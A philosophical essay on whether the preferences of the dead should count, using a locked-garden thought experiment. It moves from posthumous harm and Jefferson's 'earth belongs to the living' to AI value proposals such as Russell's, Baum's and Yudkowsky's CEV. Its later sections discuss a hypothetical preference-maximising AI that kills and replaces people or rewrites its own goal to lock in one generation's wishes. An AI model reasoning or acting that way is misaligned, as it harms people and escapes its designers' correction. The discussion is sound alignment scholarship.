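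But the salesman is alive, which suggests that Rosa's problem isn't mainly about death. With enough slanderers, his excellent life would also turn out not to be worth living. Death only allows more time for the insults to accumulate. So if Rosa's case is a good reason to reject posthumous harm, the salesman's is about as good a reason to reject unfelt harm among the living, but Kultgen argues only for rejecting the first.

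Both results come from adding up frustrations one at a time. Parfit called theories that do this *summative* and contrasted them with *global* theories, which count only preferences about one's life, or a large part of it, considered as a whole. He imagined offering to make someone an addict and then supplying the drug every morning, although it gives no pleasure. A summative theory counts thousands of strong, satisfied desires and implies that the addict's life is better, but almost anyone would refuse the offer. A global theory compares how much Rosa would mind the entire history of the cult with how much she would mind losing her hundred good years. Kultgen's own story about Rosa's thirtieth birthday suggests that she would mind losing the years more, since it would be absurd for her to give them up. A global theorist can therefore say, without needing a cap, that the cult harms Rosa but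 doesn't ruin her life. The salesman may mind thirty years of slander much more than one slander, and if so, it is worse for him.

Benefits add up in the same way as harms, which makes Bramble's example of Van Gogh more awkward. Bramble, who also cites Emily Dickinson and the singer Nick Drake, admits that posthumous benefits might be real but always too slight to stop these artists' lives from being unfortunate. He can't think of a principled reason to believe this, however, and Rosa's case suggests that their lives might not remain unfortunate even if each benefit were slight. If every museum visitor who admires a Van Gogh painting makes his life a little better, it may by now be one of the best anyone has ever had.

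Kultgen notes that Van Gogh may have mainly wanted success while he was alive, in which case his later fame didn't give him what he wanted. But Stemplowska, in *Duties to the Dead*, doesn't share Bramble's judgement. She thinks Van Gogh's life is better because his paintings bring well-founded joy to millions, by which she means that his life amounts to more. Because she relies on Kagan's distinction between a person and that person's life, she needn't say that Van Gogh himself is any better off.

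### How many people have died

The number of dead people matters to a utilitarian who counts everyone's preferences, including those of the dead. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* provides the usual figure, an estimate that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. About 8 billion of them were still alive, so there were nearly fourteen dead people for each living one.

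This estimate is very uncertain. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* applies two methods to the same older data and gets 93 billion with one and more than 140 billion with the other. A newer calculation, Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), gives 66 billion, with a plausible range of 55 to 82 billion. Most of the difference comes from birth rates. The Population Reference Bureau assumes life expectancy at birth was only about ten to twelve years for most of human history, so women must have had a great many children to keep the population from dying out. Random Lives found no evidence of a stable population with lives that short, and uses 24 years for farming societies. The lower figure therefore seems better supported, and it implies about seven dead people for each living one.

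Many of the dead never had a posthumous preference. Random Lives reports that perhaps half of all children once died before age five. By its figures, about 30 billion of the dead lived past that age, or between three and four for each person alive now. The ratio is higher among people who reached old age and had the longest time to form settled wishes. Scientific American cites demographers who found that between 5.5 and 9.5 per cent of everyone who ever reached 65 is alive today. In that group, the dead outnumber the living by roughly ten to seventeen to one.

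These ratios measure how many people might have a claim, but not how strong their combined claim is. Most of what past people wanted concerned their own times, and their wishes for later times often conflicted. Millions of Catholics and Protestants died hoping that all of Europe would end up on their side. Such wishes largely cancel out when added together. The dead are most likely to outweigh the living where generation after generation wanted the same thing.

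### Ten owners of one garden

Suppose that Ada was the tenth owner of the garden, and that the nine before her also died wanting it closed for ever, each with a strength of 10. At full weight, the ten owners' preferences add up to 100. Three hundred neighbours who each want a walk with a strength of 0.05 add up to only 15, which was enough to outweigh Ada alone. More than 2,000 neighbours would now be needed to outweigh the owners, and every further owner who died with the same wish would raise that number by 200.

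The trustee might decide that older wishes should count for less. If he gives Ada a weight of one half, the owner before her a quarter, and so on, the total is

$$10\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{1024}\right)=10\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\right)\approx 9.99$$

and the gate opens, by 15 to 9.99. However long the line of owners, their total never reaches 10, so the past can't accumulate without limit. But the outcome depends on where the discount starts and how steep it is. If Ada gets full weight and only the earlier owners' weights are halved at each step, the total is just under 20 and the gate stays locked. If the weights fall by a tenth each time instead of by half, starting at nine tenths, the total is about 59. The trustee needs a reason for the particular numbers, and "otherwise the dead would win" isn't one.

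The passage of time alone is a poor reason to discount the preferences of past generations. Stemplowska compares someone murdered in the twenty-first century with someone murdered in the eleventh. If both suffered equally and we could do as much for either, with equal confidence, she thinks favouring the recent victim would be a kind of "presentism" comparable to speciesism. An egalitarian might even give more weight to the preferences of earlier generations, since most people in the past were much poorer than people are now.

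Ignorance is a better reason to discount older wishes. We usually know less about what people wanted the longer ago they died, and Stemplowska accepts that as circumstances change, it becomes harder to say what someone's goal would mean in the new ones. But this justifies a discount for doubt, which doesn't always grow with the time since death. If the first owner left a clear letter and the ninth owner's wishes are known only by rumour, the trustee should give more weight to the first owner's. People may also have cared less about the distant future than about the decades just after their deaths. That is a reason to count their wishes about the distant future as weaker from the start, with no further discount.

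The trustee should also check whether the ten wishes are really separate. Perhaps the first owner cared passionately about keeping the garden closed, and the others kept it closed because she had. If the second owner wanted only to respect the first owner's wish, counting both at full strength repeats the mistake of counting a neighbour who merely wants Ada's wish to get its due. The total might then be much closer to 10 than to 100. This is a good way to reduce the influence of a long tradition, because it would apply equally to ten living people who all deferred to one member of the group.

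So far the neighbours' side includes only people alive now. Utilitarians normally count future people too, and future neighbours will want walks. Whether this helps the neighbours' case depends on the question Rosa raised. If one opening completely frustrates a wish for the garden to stay closed *for ever*, then opening the gate does 100 units of damage once, and every later generation can walk there without adding to it. At 15 units a generation, the walkers' total reaches 105 in the seventh generation and exceeds the damage to the dead. But if each generation of visitors frustrates the owners' wishes by another 100 units, the damage always exceeds the benefit. The trustee therefore can't add up preferences across lives without deciding how frustrations add up within a single life.

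### Caps and filters

The trustee could limit the dead directly by capping their combined weight, for example at half the total. But once the dead had reached the cap, giving weight to an eleventh owner's wish would mean reducing the weight of the other ten. That might be a fair way to allocate seats in a parliament, but it is much harder to defend if satisfying a preference is valuable in itself, because the value of satisfying Ada's preference would depend on how many other people had died.

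He could instead count only people's wishes about years in which they might still have been alive. This would exclude most of the ten owners, and property law similarly uses human lifetimes to set limits on wills. But it would also exclude almost everything that grandparents want for their grandchildren's old age, and someone who died at twenty would keep a say for much longer after death than someone who died at ninety.

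Filters remove wishes because of their content instead of their date. Many people in the past wanted their descendants to keep slaves, punish homosexuality or shun families of another religion. Few people now would want a trustee to count these wishes. Stemplowska, who thinks that what the dead wanted should have some weight in justice, sets four conditions for a preference to count. Fulfilling it must be compatible with the rest of justice, which excludes racist projects. Fulfilling it must also respect the value the preference expresses. If someone wants to be a brilliant judge of numbers and guesses that a room with 11 people in it contains 100, bringing in 89 more wouldn't give her what she wanted. The preference must be authentic, not merely a product of injustice or a stray urge the person disowned. Stemplowska is also prepared to grant that it mustn't be too irrational.

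All four conditions apply to living people as well. This is a strength, because a filter applied only to the dead would in effect discount their preferences. However, living people decide what counts as decent, and their own descendants may reject some of the preferences they let through. The filter also poses a problem for preference utilitarians, whose theory is supposed to derive what is right from what people want. If the trustee must first know which wants are decent, he is relying on some other moral view to identify them.

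Filters also don't stop the preferences of the dead from accumulating. Suppose five of the ten owners wanted the gate locked to keep out the parish's Catholics, and two more believed visitors would bring plague. A filter for decent preferences removes the first five, and a filter for informed ones removes the next two. The remaining three owners still have 30 units against the neighbours' 15. Filtering out most of the dead can't protect the living for long if the number of the dead keeps growing.

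### The living and the dead in politics

Enlightenment writers attacked the authority of the dead partly because of this accumulation. In *Foundation* (1757), an article in the French *Encyclopédie*, the economist Turgot discussed charities whose founders had tried to fix their purposes for ever. He thought that most had outlived any use they once had. Europe was still full of leper hospitals, although leprosy had almost disappeared, and people who lived off the old endowments had an interest in defending them. Meanwhile, new founders added more. He wrote that if everyone who ever lived had been given a tombstone, people would eventually have had to knock down the monuments and dig up the ashes to find land to farm.

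*Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* identifies public utility as Turgot's only test, which gives the founder's intention no weight of its own. But the leper hospitals don't show that intention should have no weight. Their founders presumably wanted to relieve the sick, so moving the money to another disease, as a court might under cy-près, could be roughly what they wanted. Ada's case is harder because nothing she cared about has disappeared.

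Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, proposed an exact limit. His letter *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it produces. If a man could burden his land with debts that outlived him, he could consume several generations' produce in his lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson applied the same reasoning to nations. Using a French mortality table, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every law, constitution and public debt should expire after that time, because most of the people who had agreed to it would be dead.

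This rule gives a past generation full authority for 19 years and none afterwards. Ada's instruction would have no natural authority even on the first day after her death, because Jefferson held that a person's land stops being theirs when they die and that heirs receive it only because society's laws allow it. He argued more bluntly in an 1824 letter, *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to John Cartwright*, that rights belong to persons and that the dead "are not even things", since the matter that composed them is now part of other animals, plants and minerals. Pitcher could accept all this about the post-mortem person and still answer that the wish belongs to Ada as she was when alive.

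Paine directed a similar argument at the British politician Edmund Burke. A century earlier, Parliament had offered the crown to William and Mary and promised them the obedience of the English people and their descendants for ever. Burke took this to mean that the English had given up any right to choose their own governors. Paine, in *The Rights of Man*, called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies, and argued that when people cease to exist, their power and wants cease with them. Old laws stay in force, he said, because the living consent to them by not repealing them. Jefferson had already rejected this idea in his letter. Factions, bribery and unequal representation can prevent a majority from repealing a law it dislikes, so the law's survival may show little about what the living want.

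Paine's claim about power is persuasive, and a preference utilitarian can accept it. Nobody in the village has to obey Ada. But the trustee is asking whether it would be better, other things being equal, if she got what she wanted, not whether she has authority over him. Her wants have ceased, but that doesn't settle whether satisfying them still has any value.

Burke answered this way of thinking in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), where he described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, because its aims take many generations to achieve. He warned that people who acted as complete masters of what they had inherited would teach their successors to respect them as little as they had respected their own ancestors. Burke's partnership suggests that the living might owe the dead something in return for what they received, but it doesn't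 give the dead final authority, since the unborn are partners too.

### What the living might owe in return

Madison answered Jefferson that the improvements the dead made put the living who benefit from them in debt, according to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*. The earth in its natural state may belong to the living, but roads, drained fields and constitutions are the work of particular people. If later generations want the benefits, they should accept some of the conditions.

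A debt of this kind depends on receiving a benefit. The neighbours want to walk in the garden Ada made, so they would benefit from her work if they could go in. But her terms keep them out, and as long as the gate stays locked, they owe her nothing on this account. The argument also gives little support to the nine earlier owners if all they did was keep the gate to a field locked. It works better for a founder who gives the public a park and asks people not to build on it.

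Reciprocity could also be forward-looking, as in Partridge's social contract, where each generation hopes that its descendants will follow its example. It is doubtful that they will, since they may not know or care how we treated our ancestors. Someone who wants a forest to survive for two centuries would probably do more good by writing persuasively about forests or creating a sound legal trust than by obeying a stranger's will. Our example could still have some influence, and a practice of honouring modest wishes may take little effort to maintain.

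Some people defend a version that doesn't depend on influence. They argue that every generation would do better under a rule that each should honour its predecessors' wishes up to a point, since each would give up a little freedom and gain a little control over the future. But a generation can ignore its ancestors' wishes without making its descendants any less likely to honour its own. Defenders reply that our descendants will face the same decision and may reason much as we do, so if we conclude that the dead can safely be ignored, that is evidence that they will conclude the same about us. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act when the action doesn't causally affect what our descendants do. The argument also depends on different generations reasoning alike, which becomes less plausible the more their values differ.

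Reciprocity, like the security of people making wills, is a reason to honor the wishes of the dead that gives them no weight of their own in the utilitarian sum. Reciprocity is also an exchange, so its terms are negotiable. A generation that wants its successors to be free to correct its mistakes would offer its ancestors very little obedience and ask very little of its successors.

### Wrongs that the victims did not live to see put right

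Some of the dead may have a stronger claim because someone treated them unjustly. Stemplowska argues that the living can sometimes mitigate an injustice after its victim has died, and may have a duty to do so. Suppose someone steals a writer's manuscript from her publisher. Returning it would remove an obstacle to her becoming a published novelist, whether or not she was still alive. Stemplowska thinks that justice is concerned with people's opportunities to have their preferences fulfilled, and that some of those opportunities continue after they die. Her argument is meant to work without assuming that the dead can be harmed or benefited.

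She distinguishes two standards. Under the permissive standard, we mitigate an injustice by improving the victim's position in any way, so if a murdered woman had wanted people to remember her, a scholarship in her name would help. Under the narrow standard, we have to restore part of what the injustice took. If murder prevented an activist from giving money to a forest fund, someone could make the donation for her. It wouldn't be her own act, but it would achieve something she cared about and lost the chance to achieve herself.

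One might object that we need the victim's consent. If a vandal ruins a fence that someone is painting, a stranger shouldn't repaint it while the painter is asleep, because the painter might want to do the whole job himself. Stemplowska answers that we ask living people because they can change their minds, which the dead can't do. This explains why asking is pointless after a death, but the painter might still have hated a stranger finishing his fence. Stemplowska accepts that we need a reasonable idea of what the victim wanted, and suggests that when we know very little, we can often assume that people wanted to be remembered. Nobody is entitled to more than a fair share of remembrance, though she thinks it may be right to give a victim more if the victim wanted it.

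History contains an enormous number of victims, and Stemplowska doesn't think their claims expire. She expects the living to come first in most cases, because we can do much more for them. The claims of the living and the dead don't always compete, since people who have voted, campaigned and given money still have time to remember the dead. But being alive doesn't in itself give someone priority. She imagines that someone has unjustly ruined two people's reputations and we can restore only one. One victim is dead, and the other is alive but will never feel any effect of what we do. She sees no reason to favour the living one when it comes to what we owe the victims.

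Her view lets the trustee distinguish between the ten owners without relying on dates. Suppose the neighbours' great-grandparents drove the third owner out of the village because of her religion, and her last wish was that nobody should picnic on the lawn they took from her. Many people will feel that this wish deserves more respect than the other nine. A preference utilitarian can't easily agree, because her wish has a strength of 10 like the others, and the injustice changes the sum only if it strengthened her wish.

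### Evidence about value and claims on the living

In *Orthodoxy* (1908), the English writer G. K. Chesterton called tradition "the democracy of the dead". He wrote that democrats object to disqualifying people by the accident of birth, and that respecting tradition means not disqualifying them by the accident of death. He was mainly defending beliefs that ordinary people had handed down against experts who dismissed them. He thought a legend told by most of a village was more likely to be sane than a book by one eccentric. Burke similarly distrusted each person's private stock of reason and recommended drawing on what nations had learned over centuries. Literally counting the votes of the dead would be a different proposal, under which the living would lose whenever most of the dead agreed, because the dead far outnumber them.

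Someone who gives the preferences of the dead no weight can still accept these reasons to treat the past as evidence. Suppose the ten owners kept the garden closed because they believed that visitors would trample the rare orchids. Their agreement is some evidence that visitors would. If a botanist then shows that the orchids would be safe, their agreement no longer counts as evidence, however many owners there were and however strongly they felt. Their agreement is also better evidence if each owner watched the orchids for thirty years than if the other nine took the first one's word for it.

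But if Ada's wish is a claim, satisfying it has value in itself, even if she was wrong about the orchids, unless she wanted the gate closed only for their sake. The trustee can't dismiss her claim by showing that she was mistaken about gardens, though he may find that other people's preferences outweigh it. This difference matters most for moral views that people now reject. Someone who has carefully considered why earlier generations condemned homosexuality, and found their reasons bad, has given those views enough weight as evidence. But if those generations are also claimants, their wish that nobody should live that way still counts in the sum, and a preference utilitarian needs a filter to remove it.

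## Whether the dead are counted in proposals for an AI's values

An AI built to satisfy everyone's preferences might apply a single rule to every estate, monument and forest in its care, so its designers have to decide whether "everyone" includes the dead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a well-known proposal of roughly this kind. Baum (2024) reports in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that Russell suggests building AI systems whose "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". Baum adds that few existing systems combine many people's values in this way, and that those are mainly for research. Most of the debate is about future systems, especially a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

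Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three decisions. Designers of such a system must decide whose values the AI takes into account (standing), how it identifies those values (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation). In the trustee's sum, these correspond to the set $S$, the strengths $s_i$ and the weights $w_i$.

Baum argues that designers cannot avoid the question of standing by letting the AI work out what society thinks about it, because a vote on who may vote already needs voters. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. This shows that somebody has to choose a starting group, and that the group can later enlarge itself. But few people would now say that women had no claim to a vote until men agreed.

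Baum's 2020 paper discusses standing for psychopaths, children, future generations, animals, ecosystems and AI systems. It never mentions the dead, although some of its arguments apply to them. Baum thinks excluding children may do little damage as long as their parents have standing, since parents care about their children. By the same reasoning, excluding someone who died last year may make little difference while her family is alive, but excluding someone who died in 1400 would make more.

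If AI systems had standing, people could copy them until they outvoted all humans. Baum says that refusing them standing only because of this would arguably be unjust, and compares it to white South Africans denying the vote to the black majority under apartheid. If so, excluding the dead would also require some reason beyond the fact that they would outvote the living.

Baum's 2024 paper briefly mentions the dead. It lists several ethically defensible options, including giving standing only to those who currently exist, which excludes past and future generations. It also cites work on whether the dead should have a say in a democracy. Some democratic theorists would give a say to everyone a decision affects, others to everyone who is subject to it. Ada is no longer subject to anyone's decisions. Whether opening her garden affects her depends on whether it can be bad for her, so a designer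 who wants to include everyone affected must first take a position on posthumous harm.

Baum also suggests that it may not matter much whether an AI combines people's values or follows a fixed ethical theory, because the question of who counts arises either way. This is plausible for future generations, who will have both values and experiences, but less so for the dead. An AI that maximises happiness would leave Ada out without needing a rule about standing, while one that satisfies preferences would need such a rule.

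### Whose wishes a superintelligence would start from

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has directly answered whether the dead are counted in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal for what a superintelligence should do. Under CEV, the AI would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Arbital's reference page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates extrapolation with a friend who asks you for orange juice. There is none in the fridge, so you bring lemonade because you think your friend would have asked for it if they had seen inside. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. For example, nearly everyone would want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave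 those alone.

CEV differs from preference utilitarianism in using the wishes people would have instead of the ones they do have, and in looking for broad agreement instead of the highest total. But it still has to start with somebody's wishes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the people it starts with the extrapolation base, and he lists "people who lived in the past but are now dead" among those whose inclusion is an open question. The list also includes embryos, people with severe dementia, future people, animals and digital minds.

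Bostrom says designers could start with the adults who are alive when the AI is created and let their extrapolated wishes determine whether to include anyone else. He points out that borderline cases such as fetuses are relatively few, so the result may not depend much on where designers draw the line. The dead, however, outnumber the living by about seven to one, even on the lower estimate. Bostrom also warns that if the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous group among those initially included could block protection for everyone else. He was thinking of animals and digital minds, but people who wanted land that the dead had set aside could also block protection for the wishes of the dead.

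In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) starts from the billions of humans "as they exist today" and lets the majority decide whether to admit chimpanzees later. One reader asked whether the data would also include historical humans. Yudkowsky explained how the AI would model each person's mind but didn't address historical humans.

Elsewhere in the same work, Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be glad that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would be disgusted by interracial marriage. He is discussing whether an AI's programmers should inspect the future it plans before allowing that future to happen, since a good future might horrify them too. But the example also illustrates a common reason for not counting the dead, which is that many of them had values we now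 find terrible.

Extrapolation makes this reason much weaker. An AI that included the abolitionists would use the views they would hold if they knew what we know and had considered the arguments for a long time, not the views they held in 1800. Anyone who trusts this process to correct the prejudices of the living should also expect it to correct many of the abolitionists' prejudices.

### Why Yudkowsky leaves out the dead

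Yudkowsky concedes on Arbital that two possible reasons for excluding the dead are weak. He can't say that they contributed nothing, since they include people like I. J. Good, the mathematician who wrote in the 1960s about a possible "intelligence explosion". And their extrapolated wishes are less likely to be alien to us than those of animals or extraterrestrials.

He relies instead on the claim that "the people who are still alive" is a simple group for everyone to agree on, and that it includes everyone who takes part in politics today. He means that it is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. He argues that if it would be fair to include Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, a supermajority of the living, once extrapolated, can decide to include him. He adds that Szilard will not return to object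 if the designers don't guarantee this in advance.

His discussion of animals explains why he needs this argument. He gives two reasons for not extrapolating animals. If animals matter, extrapolated humans will realise this and protect them, and extrapolated animals might want dreadful things. But he sees that the people building the AI could use the same reasons to extrapolate only themselves, because they could promise to care about everyone else, who might also want dreadful things. So he needs a reason to include living people outside the project that doesn't also apply to animals and the dead. His answer is that living people can object, withdraw their support or fight for control of the AI.

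That is a reason for bargaining with the living, and gives no reason to think that Ada's wish matters less than theirs. It also leaves out some of the people Yudkowsky wants to include. Very young children and tribes who have never heard of AI can't protest. Nor can people frozen after their legal death in the hope that someone will revive them, whom he would include if revival is possible. He gives four further reasons for counting these groups:

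- Ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead people.
- They will be present in the future that the AI shapes.
- Their relatives might be offended if the AI ignored them.
- Including them keeps the boundary simple.

The first reason is moral, but it is an intuition about the point in dispute, and someone who thinks opening the gate is bad for Ada may not share it. Being present in the future is a better reason, since people who will live under the AI have far more at stake than people who won't. But suppose Ada's sister also wants the garden closed, and Ada dies an hour before the AI starts and her sister an hour after. Neither will see what becomes of the garden, yet the sister's wishes count and Ada's don't. As for the other two reasons, Ada also has relatives who might take offence, and "everyone who has ever lived" is about as simple a boundary as "everyone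 alive".

It may be unfair to ask for more than this. Yudkowsky describes CEV as an attempt "not to be a jerk", and Bostrom notes that people needn't treat it as a moral theory. Counting only the living has clear advantages as a compromise between people who might otherwise fight over a superintelligence. Even a preference utilitarian could support it on those grounds. If counting the dead led every nation to claim extra influence for its ancestors, the conflict might do more harm than leaving the dead out. But this reason is indirect, like the security of people making wills. An impartial AI can't use it to judge how much value there is in satisfying Ada's wish, because her inability to protest has no bearing on how strongly she wanted the garden closed.

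Yudkowsky might reply that the designers aren't making the final decision about the dead. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he prefers starting points that people can change later, because programmers are likely to make mistakes. If the base included only the living, they could vote to admit the dead. If it included the dead from the start, the living would be outnumbered and would find it much harder to remove them. This is an advantage of starting with the living, but they have a stake in the vote, because respecting the wishes of the dead can leave the living with less. The arrangement also puts the burden of proof only on those who want to include the dead, since nobody has to persuade a supermajority to count living people such as Ada's neighbours.

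### Whether "everyone alive" is the obvious choice

A commenter on the Arbital page doesn't think the living are an especially natural group to count. He imagines several people who each propose a different rule. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive. Carol, who is rich, wants people weighted by their current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to include future generations. The commenter thinks none of these choices is obvious enough to rule out reasonable disagreement.

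He also argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to resist. Equal weight would give the people with the most power over AI a reason to resist, since it would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

If influence depends on the ability to cause trouble, the dead get none, but an uncontacted tribe gets almost none either. Yudkowsky wants to give the tribe the same weight as the investors, so he needs a moral principle about equality. He then has to explain why that principle stops applying when someone dies, which seems to me the most serious problem for his argument.

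### An AI that can change who is alive

An AI powerful enough to follow any of these rules might also be able to affect who is alive. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010) begins with a question that someone asked on an online forum for utilitarians. If the goal is to make people's preferences match the world, wouldn't it be easier to change the preferences? Dai considers an AI that tries to maximise

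$$U(w) = \sum_{i \in P(w)} u_i(w)$$

where $w$ is a possible history of the world, $P(w)$ is the set of people who exist at any time in that history, and $u_i(w)$ is how good the history is according to person $i$. Dai points out that this AI might kill everyone and create new people whose preferences are easier to satisfy. Or it might just persuade the existing people to be happier with things as they are.

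On the most natural reading, $P(w)$ includes the dead, because they are part of the world's history. Counting them lowers the total the AI can get by killing people, but not always by enough to prevent it. Suppose there are 100 people, each with a score of 5 if the AI leaves them alone. If it kills them, each has a score of −8, because they badly wanted to go on living. The AI could replace them with 100 people who would each have a score of 10. If it stopped counting people once they died, replacing everyone would raise its total from 500 to 1,000. If it kept counting them, the total would be 1,000 − 800 = 200, so it would leave them alone. But if the new people would each have a score of 14, the total would be 1,400 − 800 = 600, and the AI would kill everyone.

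To avoid this, Dai considers an AI that counts only the people who exist when it makes its decision:

$$U_t(w) = \sum_{i \in A(t)} u_i(w)$$

Here $A(t)$ is the set of people alive at time $t$. The AI no longer gains anything by creating people who are easy to please, because they aren't in the set when it decides. But its goal now changes whenever someone is born or dies.

Suppose the AI starts running while Ada is alive and her wish outweighs her neighbours' wishes. It can predict that after her death it will stop counting her and open the gate, which would be a mistake according to its present goal. It can prevent this by rewriting its goal so that it always counts exactly the people alive today. The trustee who counted only the living had a similar reason to act before Ada's death, but he couldn't rewrite his own future motives.

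If the AI does this, a rule meant to give control to the living will eventually give it to the dead. After about 130 years, everyone whose preferences the AI counts will have died. It will still serve those preferences and won't count those of anyone born since it started. Jefferson complained about laws that outlive the people who agreed to them, but later generations can at least try to repeal a law. Dai doubts that many utilitarians would want the people alive on one arbitrary date to determine the whole future.

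One reader replied that many people alive now care about future generations, so an AI serving them would too. That is probably true, but later generations would then depend on the kindness of people who had died before they were born. Another reader objected that only a badly programmed AI would rewrite its goal. An AI whose goal is to serve whoever is alive at each time has no reason to switch to always serving the people alive on one date. This seems right if the designers specify the goal carefully. But when someone died, such an AI would drop their wishes about what happens afterward, just when it could start to carry them out.

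CEV is meant to avoid permanently basing an AI's values on the people alive on one date. It uses their extrapolated wishes once, then replaces itself with whatever those wishes favour. The replacement could give later generations a vote or give some weight to the dead, but either would depend on what the first group would want.

### Rewarding people for killing their rivals

People could also exploit the rule. Baum imagines one country that invests in AI research and another that invests in weapons. The first builds a powerful AI that will follow the values of all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the killers' values. Baum points out that nothing in a rule giving standing to all living adults makes this wrong, because the victims no longer have standing. The objection has to be based on something else, such as the law or another moral theory.

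Baum thinks that past killings already have a similar effect. If they had not been subjected to genocide, Indigenous peoples might be a large majority in the Americas today. Baum says that Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight than others to nonhuman beings and future generations, so an AI that learned its values from people now alive would probably give both less weight than if the genocide had not happened. He argues that designers who didn't correct for this would in effect be accepting that "might makes right".

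Counting the dead would remove part of the incentive to kill people, since the victims' wishes would still count. Designers might prefer the simpler remedy of counting everyone who was alive on some earlier date, before anyone could have planned to influence the AI. This would also count the people who had died since that date.

Counting the dead would do less about the older killings. Much of Baum's complaint concerns people who were never born because their would-be ancestors were killed, and those people aren't among the dead. Counting the dead also wouldn't stop a government from encouraging births among its supporters, or a company from making millions of copies of an AI that shared its values. Baum discusses both as ways to influence an AI of this kind.

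### Hanson's suggestion

Dai suggests that an idea from the economist Robin Hanson might help. As Dai describes it, Hanson tries to take account of everyone's preferences, including those of past people, future people and people who could exist but never will. An AI that followed this rule would always count the same people, and it couldn't change whom it counted by killing or creating anyone.

The difficulty is how to count the people who could have existed. Dai didn't think Hanson had worked this out in detail, and asked whether the AI would give equal weight to every logically possible set of preferences. A reader pointed out that the preferences would then all cancel out, because for every possible person who wants Ada's garden closed, another wants it open just as strongly. Dai agreed, and said the question was meant to show that the idea was incomplete.

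This difficulty comes from people whose existence depends on what the AI decides. The dead are the easiest group in Hanson's suggestion to include, because they actually had their preferences and nothing an AI does can change which people have already lived. The AI could leave out merely possible people and count everyone who exists in the past, present or future, but that is Dai's original sum, which might reward it for replacing us.

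### What the different rules mean for Ada

The practical difference between these rules depends partly on whether Ada dies before or after the AI starts running. The table assumes that her wish outweighs her neighbours' combined wishes if the AI counts it. In the first three rows, nobody else cares whether the AI respects her wish.

| Whose preferences the AI counts | If Ada dies before it starts | If Ada dies after it starts |
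|---|---|---|
| Whoever is alive at the time | Opens the gate | Opens the gate once she is dead |
| Whoever was alive when it started | Opens the gate | Keeps the gate closed |
| Everyone who has ever lived | Keeps the gate closed | Keeps the gate closed |
| Whoever is alive, when many of them want her wish respected | Keeps the gate closed while enough of them care | Keeps the gate closed while enough of them care |

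The second rule seems the hardest to defend. If Ada dies just after the AI starts, her garden could stay closed even when thousands of people born later want to walk there, but if she dies just before, her wish is ignored. The third rule avoids this arbitrary difference but brings back all the problems of adding up the wishes of past generations.

The last row is closest to what Yudkowsky means when he says the living can choose to include the dead. But having friends who care about your wishes doesn't give you standing. On Arbital, he considers a model in which everyone has a limited amount of influence and can use more of it on the issues they care about most. He thinks it is fair to expect people who care about animals to use some of their influence on protecting animals. Similarly, Ada's friends could use some of theirs to keep her garden closed, but they would have less for their own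 concerns.

CEV might not settle whether to open the gate. If, after extrapolation, half the neighbours still wanted to walk in the garden and half still wanted to respect Ada's will, the AI would leave the decision to the trustee. If the AI included Ada in the extrapolation, it would consider what she would have wanted if she had known more and thought for longer. She might have come to like her neighbours and decided to let them in. An AI following CEV could therefore give Ada full standing and still go against the instructions in her will. A preference utilitarian AI that counted her actual wish would be less likely to do so.

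A very capable AI might also be able to avoid the conflict by making the neighbours another garden they liked as much. The commenter who questioned Yudkowsky's boundary agrees that greater wealth would reduce conflict between people who just want to live happy, normal lives. But he points out that many people also have preferences about the world as a whole, and that these compete however plentiful resources are. Such an AI could easily respect Ada's wish, but if someone died hoping that all of Europe would share his religion, his wish would be no easier to reconcile with other people's.

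The dead may also influence an AI that gives them no standing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers the company's general-access AI models, says that human concepts are a natural default for Claude because of the role of human text in its training. People who have since died wrote some of that text. An AI could learn from them what a promise or an inheritance is and still give no weight to what they wanted.

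## How an AI could learn what the dead wanted

Even an AI that gave Ada's wish full weight would have to find out what it was. It could read her instructions, or look for clues in her other writings and her actions. It could also use a model trained on her letters to predict what she would say now, but that is much riskier.

### Instructions, letters and habits

Ada's will is the best evidence of what she wanted, because she wrote it to tell people what to do after her death. But it has gaps. She asked for the garden to stay closed to the public but didn't say whether that includes a botanist who wants to see the orchids. Like Louise Johnston's order to demolish her house, the will is also poor evidence of how strongly Ada felt.

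Most people leave less than this. *Two in Three Japanese Adults Want "Digital Estate" Deleted After Death* reports a survey by the market research company Rakuten Insight about how Japanese adults prepare for the end of their lives. Only 4 per cent were already preparing, while 58.6 per cent planned to start "when the time comes", and some of them will presumably leave it too late.

A person's conduct can fill some gaps. If Ada turned down a large sum from a magazine that wanted to photograph the garden, she must have cared a lot about keeping it private. If she let a botanist in every spring, she probably didn't think of botanists as the public. An AI might be better than the trustee at finding such clues, since it could read forty years of letters in a few minutes. But most of what people do and write is about their own lifetimes. Ada kept visitors out while she was using the garden, so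 without the will, the trustee could reasonably guess that she had only wanted some peace.

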